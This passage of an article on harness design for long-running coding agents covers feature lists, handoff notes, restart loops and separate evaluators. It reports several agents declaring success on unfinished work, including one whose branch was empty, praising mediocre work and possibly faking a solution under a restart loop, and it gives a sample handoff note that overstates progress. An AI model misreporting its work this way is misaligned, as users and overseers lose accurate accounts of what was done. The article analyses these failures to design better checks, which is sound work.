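- a first commit in git, a version-control system, which shows the files it added

The feature list for the chat-site clone had over 200 entries, each with a description, steps for testing the feature and a "passes" field, which the agent set to false in the first session. In Anthropic's example, the entry for the "new chat" button has five steps, from opening the main page to confirming that the conversation appears in the sidebar. If 40 features work when a later session starts, the agent can see from the list that more than 160 entries are still marked false.

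Prabaker and Wilson described the routine of the later sessions. The agent reads the progress file, runs the script and a quick test to confirm that the program starts, and picks one feature that doesn't pass yet. It builds the feature and tests it in a browser. If the feature works, the agent commits the code and marks its entry as passing. The harness then starts another session if any entries are not yet passing. Working on one feature at a time limits the damage when a session runs out of context, because the latest commit should contain a working program.

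The team kept the feature list in JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. But the agent still sets the "passes" field itself, so the list is only as reliable as the agent's testing. Another risk, Wilson said, is that the first session could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

Anthropic was cautious about how widely the harness would apply. RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says It Solved The Long-running AI Agent Problem*, a news report whose headline overstates Anthropic's post, quotes the company describing the harness as "one possible set of solutions". Anthropic had demonstrated it only on web applications and had not established whether one general-purpose agent or several specialised ones work better.

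### Notes the model writes unprompted

Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 also often wrote unrequested notes in files such as SUMMARY.md and CHANGELOG.md, both for the user and for its own later reference. The company saw a chance to remove some of Devin's memory management and let the model handle it.

When Cognition relied on the agent's notes without its own compaction and summarisation systems, performance fell and the agent lacked specific knowledge it needed. Cognition published no figures for the drop. Some notes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and in some cases the agent used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. Telling the agent to use its earlier notes helped in certain cases, but less than Devin's existing memory systems did. Cognition thought better prompts would very likely improve the notes.

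An agent may wrap up early because a handoff note paraphrased the task. If a user asks for ten features and the first agent's note calls them "the main booking features", the next agent might build five, find that bookings work and stop. Nothing in its context would show that half the requested features were missing. Each later rewrite of the note can lose a little more of the original request.

A harness can prevent this by copying the user's request into every session, which requires no judgement from the model. Prabaker and Wilson described a harness that regularly inserts the original specification into its agents' sessions.

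### A poor note and a better one

Suppose a user asks for a website for a tool library, which lends out drills and ladders. The request lists ten features and two conditions. The agent has finished four features when the harness ends its session, and it leaves this note:

> I built the tool library website. Sign-up, sign-in, browsing and search work well, and the code is clean. Reservations and some staff features would be useful additions. My context is almost full, so this is a good place to stop.

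The note describes the website as already built and presents the missing features as optional extras. It leaves out the user's two conditions and gives the next agent no way to check that the four features work. The remark about context was true only of the old session, but a new agent might apply it to its own session. An agent that trusted this note could reasonably tidy the code and report success with only four of the ten features built.

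A better note begins with the user's request, word for word:

> Build a website for our tool library. Members should be able to (1) sign up, (2) sign in, (3) browse the tools, (4) search by name, (5) reserve a tool, (6) cancel a reservation and (7) see when their loans are due. The site should (8) email members the day before a tool is due. Staff should be able to (9) record returns and (10) download all loans as a spreadsheet. Don't change the members table, and don't send real emails while testing.

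It then lists each feature with its status and a check that any agent can repeat:

| Feature | Status | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sign up | Passes | Create a member, and the welcome page appears |
| 2. Sign in | Passes | The new member can sign in, and a wrong password fails |
| 3. Browse | Passes | The tools page lists all 12 sample tools |
| 4. Search | Passes | "Drill" finds three tools and "piano" finds none |
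| 5. Reserve | Not started | After one member reserves a drill, another can't take it for the same day |
| 6. Cancel | Not started | After a cancellation, the drill is available again |
| 7. Due dates | Not started | The member's page shows a due date for each loan |
| 8. Reminder | Not started | A loan due tomorrow puts one message in the test outbox |
| 9. Returns | Not started | After staff record a return, the loan leaves the member's page |
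| 10. Download | Not started | The spreadsheet contains every loan, including past ones |

It ends with instructions for the next session:

> Start the site and repeat checks 1 to 4. If one fails, change its status and repair the feature. Then build feature 5. The reservations table exists, but no page uses it yet. The project is finished only when all ten checks pass on the final version of the code. If a feature needs something that only the user can provide, record what is missing and go on to the next feature. This session began with an empty context window, and the harness will start another session if the window fills up.

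This note takes up well under 1,000 tokens, less than a third of an average step in the example session. Its finishing condition depends on ten checks, so an agent can't meet it with only four working features. The closing promise is useful only if the harness starts another session.

### When the note is wrong

The instruction to repeat the checks protects against mistakes in the note. Push to Prod, a developer's newsletter, described an agent that resumed a failed run, trusted a half-finished to-do list and declared success, although the branch meant to hold its work was empty. The developer changed the harness to commit work whenever a run fails, and told resuming agents to compare the list with the branch before continuing. With that check, the agent would have found the empty branch and started over.

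Repeating four checks at the start of every session takes little time, but repeating 200 would take up much of the session. That is a good reason for Anthropic's harness to start with one quick test of the whole program.

The word "passes" also doesn't show who ran the check. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, the speaker recommended replacing the yes-or-no flag with a record of the product, the scope of the claim, the standard, the evidence, the verifier, the person with authority to sign off, the remaining risk and the next action. In one example, the agent that wrote a code change has reported its tests and documentation complete, but independent verification and approval are still pending. For the tool library, such a record would show that only the agent that built the search feature had tested it.

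Prabaker recommended keeping two documents: a timestamped log of attempts, bugs and fixes, and a general description of the project and its files. The log should keep a new agent from repeating failed attempts. But a long list of failures could also make it more likely to give up, if Xia and colleagues are right that failed searches in the history had that effect on their agents. Recording why each attempt failed and an option the agent hasn't tried might reduce that risk, but neither team tested this.

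No note can include everything, and Anthropic points out that it is hard to know which tokens later turns will need. Its Managed Agents service therefore stores each session's full log outside the context window, and the agent can fetch any part of it. Such a record may not help much. Fan and colleagues found that models rarely used a way to recover deleted material and were no more accurate with it. Saving the full history to a file didn't help GPT-5.3-Codex either. Requirements therefore belong in the note itself.

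### Loops that restart the agent

Some harnesses continue the work after an agent sends its final message. Prabaker and Wilson traced a well-known version, the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, to Geoffrey Huntley, who introduced it in July 2025. A script repeatedly gives a coding agent the same prompt, and each time the agent picks one task from a plan and works on it in a fresh session.

A Claude Code plugin with the same name keeps the agent in one session and compacts the history. When the agent tries to stop, a hook (a small program that the harness runs at a set moment) sends it back to the task. The loop ends after a maximum number of rounds or when the agent writes an agreed phrase to say the work is complete.

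The plugin still depends on the agent to write the phrase only when the work is finished. It mainly prevents accidental endings, such as when Fable 5 announces its next step without making the tool call. A harness that ran the ten tool-library checks itself, and stopped only when they all passed, would also catch an agent that mistakenly wrote the phrase too early.

Sending an agent back to work in the same session is less likely to help if its history caused it to stop early, as may have happened with Xia's search agents. A fresh session removes the history but adds the overhead of a reset to every round.

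Loops waste effort if they keep running after the agent has finished. If the agent completes the tool library in round 12 of 50 and the harness doesn't check for completion, the agent could spend the remaining 38 rounds polishing working features and might break them. Later edits broke correct fixes in some of the runs that Cim and colleagues studied.

Loops that send the agent back to work also waste effort when the agent can't finish. The reminder emails might need a mail-server password that only the user has. If the agent completes the other nine features and asks for the password, a loop that keeps sending it back will use up its rounds and may lead it to fake a solution. The harness therefore needs a way to report the obstacle to the user and stop.

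### Separate evaluators

Fixed tests can't check everything, and Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Its engineer therefore had a separate agent, the evaluator, judge the work by using the program in a browser as a user would.

The engineer gave this harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a blog post about the experiment, reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took 6 hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The agent had wrapped up early, since this central feature was broken and it probably had plenty of room left in its context window to test and repair it. The 20-minute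 run gives no reason to think that the context window caused the early wrap-up.

The harness produced a game that the engineer could play, but the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution. A planning agent had also expanded the request into 16 features across ten stages, and the harness spent more than 20 times as much.

Before each stage, the building agent and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. The agreement for the level editor contained 27 criteria. Agreeing in advance makes it harder for the building agent to reduce the scope later and call the result complete, because the evaluator checks the program against criteria written before the code.

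An evaluator can also approve unfinished work. Early versions found real faults, decided they weren't serious and passed the program anyway. The engineer read the logs, looked for poor judgements and rewrote the evaluator's instructions over several rounds. Anthropic still found this far easier than making the building agent critical of its own work.

With Opus 4.6, the engineer ran the evaluator at the end of the build instead of at every stage. It was still useful on the browser-based music program, where its first report listed two features missing from the specification's requirements, movable clips on the timeline and control panels for the instruments. On tasks the model handled well alone, Anthropic considered the evaluator unnecessary overhead.

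Extra rounds of criticism don't always improve the result. In the engineer's website-design experiments, which ran for 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours, scores generally rose and then levelled off. The engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one, so a harness that always keeps the final version can do extra work and end up with a worse result.

### Few measured comparisons

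The evidence on resets, notes and restart loops consists mostly of case reports without controls. Zaninotto (2026) audited 246 open-source repositories and read 57 publications about coding harnesses for *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*. He concluded that almost the only proper measurement was a test of eight harnesses. They all ran the same model on the same 25 tasks, and their success rates ranged from 68% to 88%.

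Even that result is weak. The rates correspond to 17 and 22 solved tasks, assuming one attempt at each. If each of the eight harnesses had a 78% chance of solving any task, the best and worst would still differ by almost six tasks on average. The test also compared whole harnesses, so it can't show what a reset or a handoff note contributes.

Fan and colleagues ran a more careful comparison, with five ways of managing context and four window sizes. Managing the context helped mostly by preventing it from overflowing, and the benefit grew as the window shrank. Deleting old material by fixed rules before summarising was the most efficient method overall. Managing the context let agents work for longer without substantially changing how they behaved. The comparison covered ways of shortening a history, so it doesn't show whether a new agent with a good note would do better.

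Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 create sub-agents, which also start with fresh windows, improved its results on BrowseComp by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. But the main agent keeps its own history, and sub-agents add work, so the gain can't be credited to the fresh windows alone.

Anthropic came closest to a controlled test of its harness when the engineer tried to simplify it. After a drastic cut, the engineer could not reproduce the earlier results or tell which parts mattered, so they removed one part at a time and reviewed the effect. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, so the model changed along with the harness, and the engineer had already dropped the resets.

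Comparing handoff notes would be simpler. A researcher could copy the tool-library project after the fourth feature and start 30 agents from the poor note, 30 from the better one and 30 from a compaction summary. The project files would be identical, so any large difference in how many agents finished all ten features would come from their starting text.
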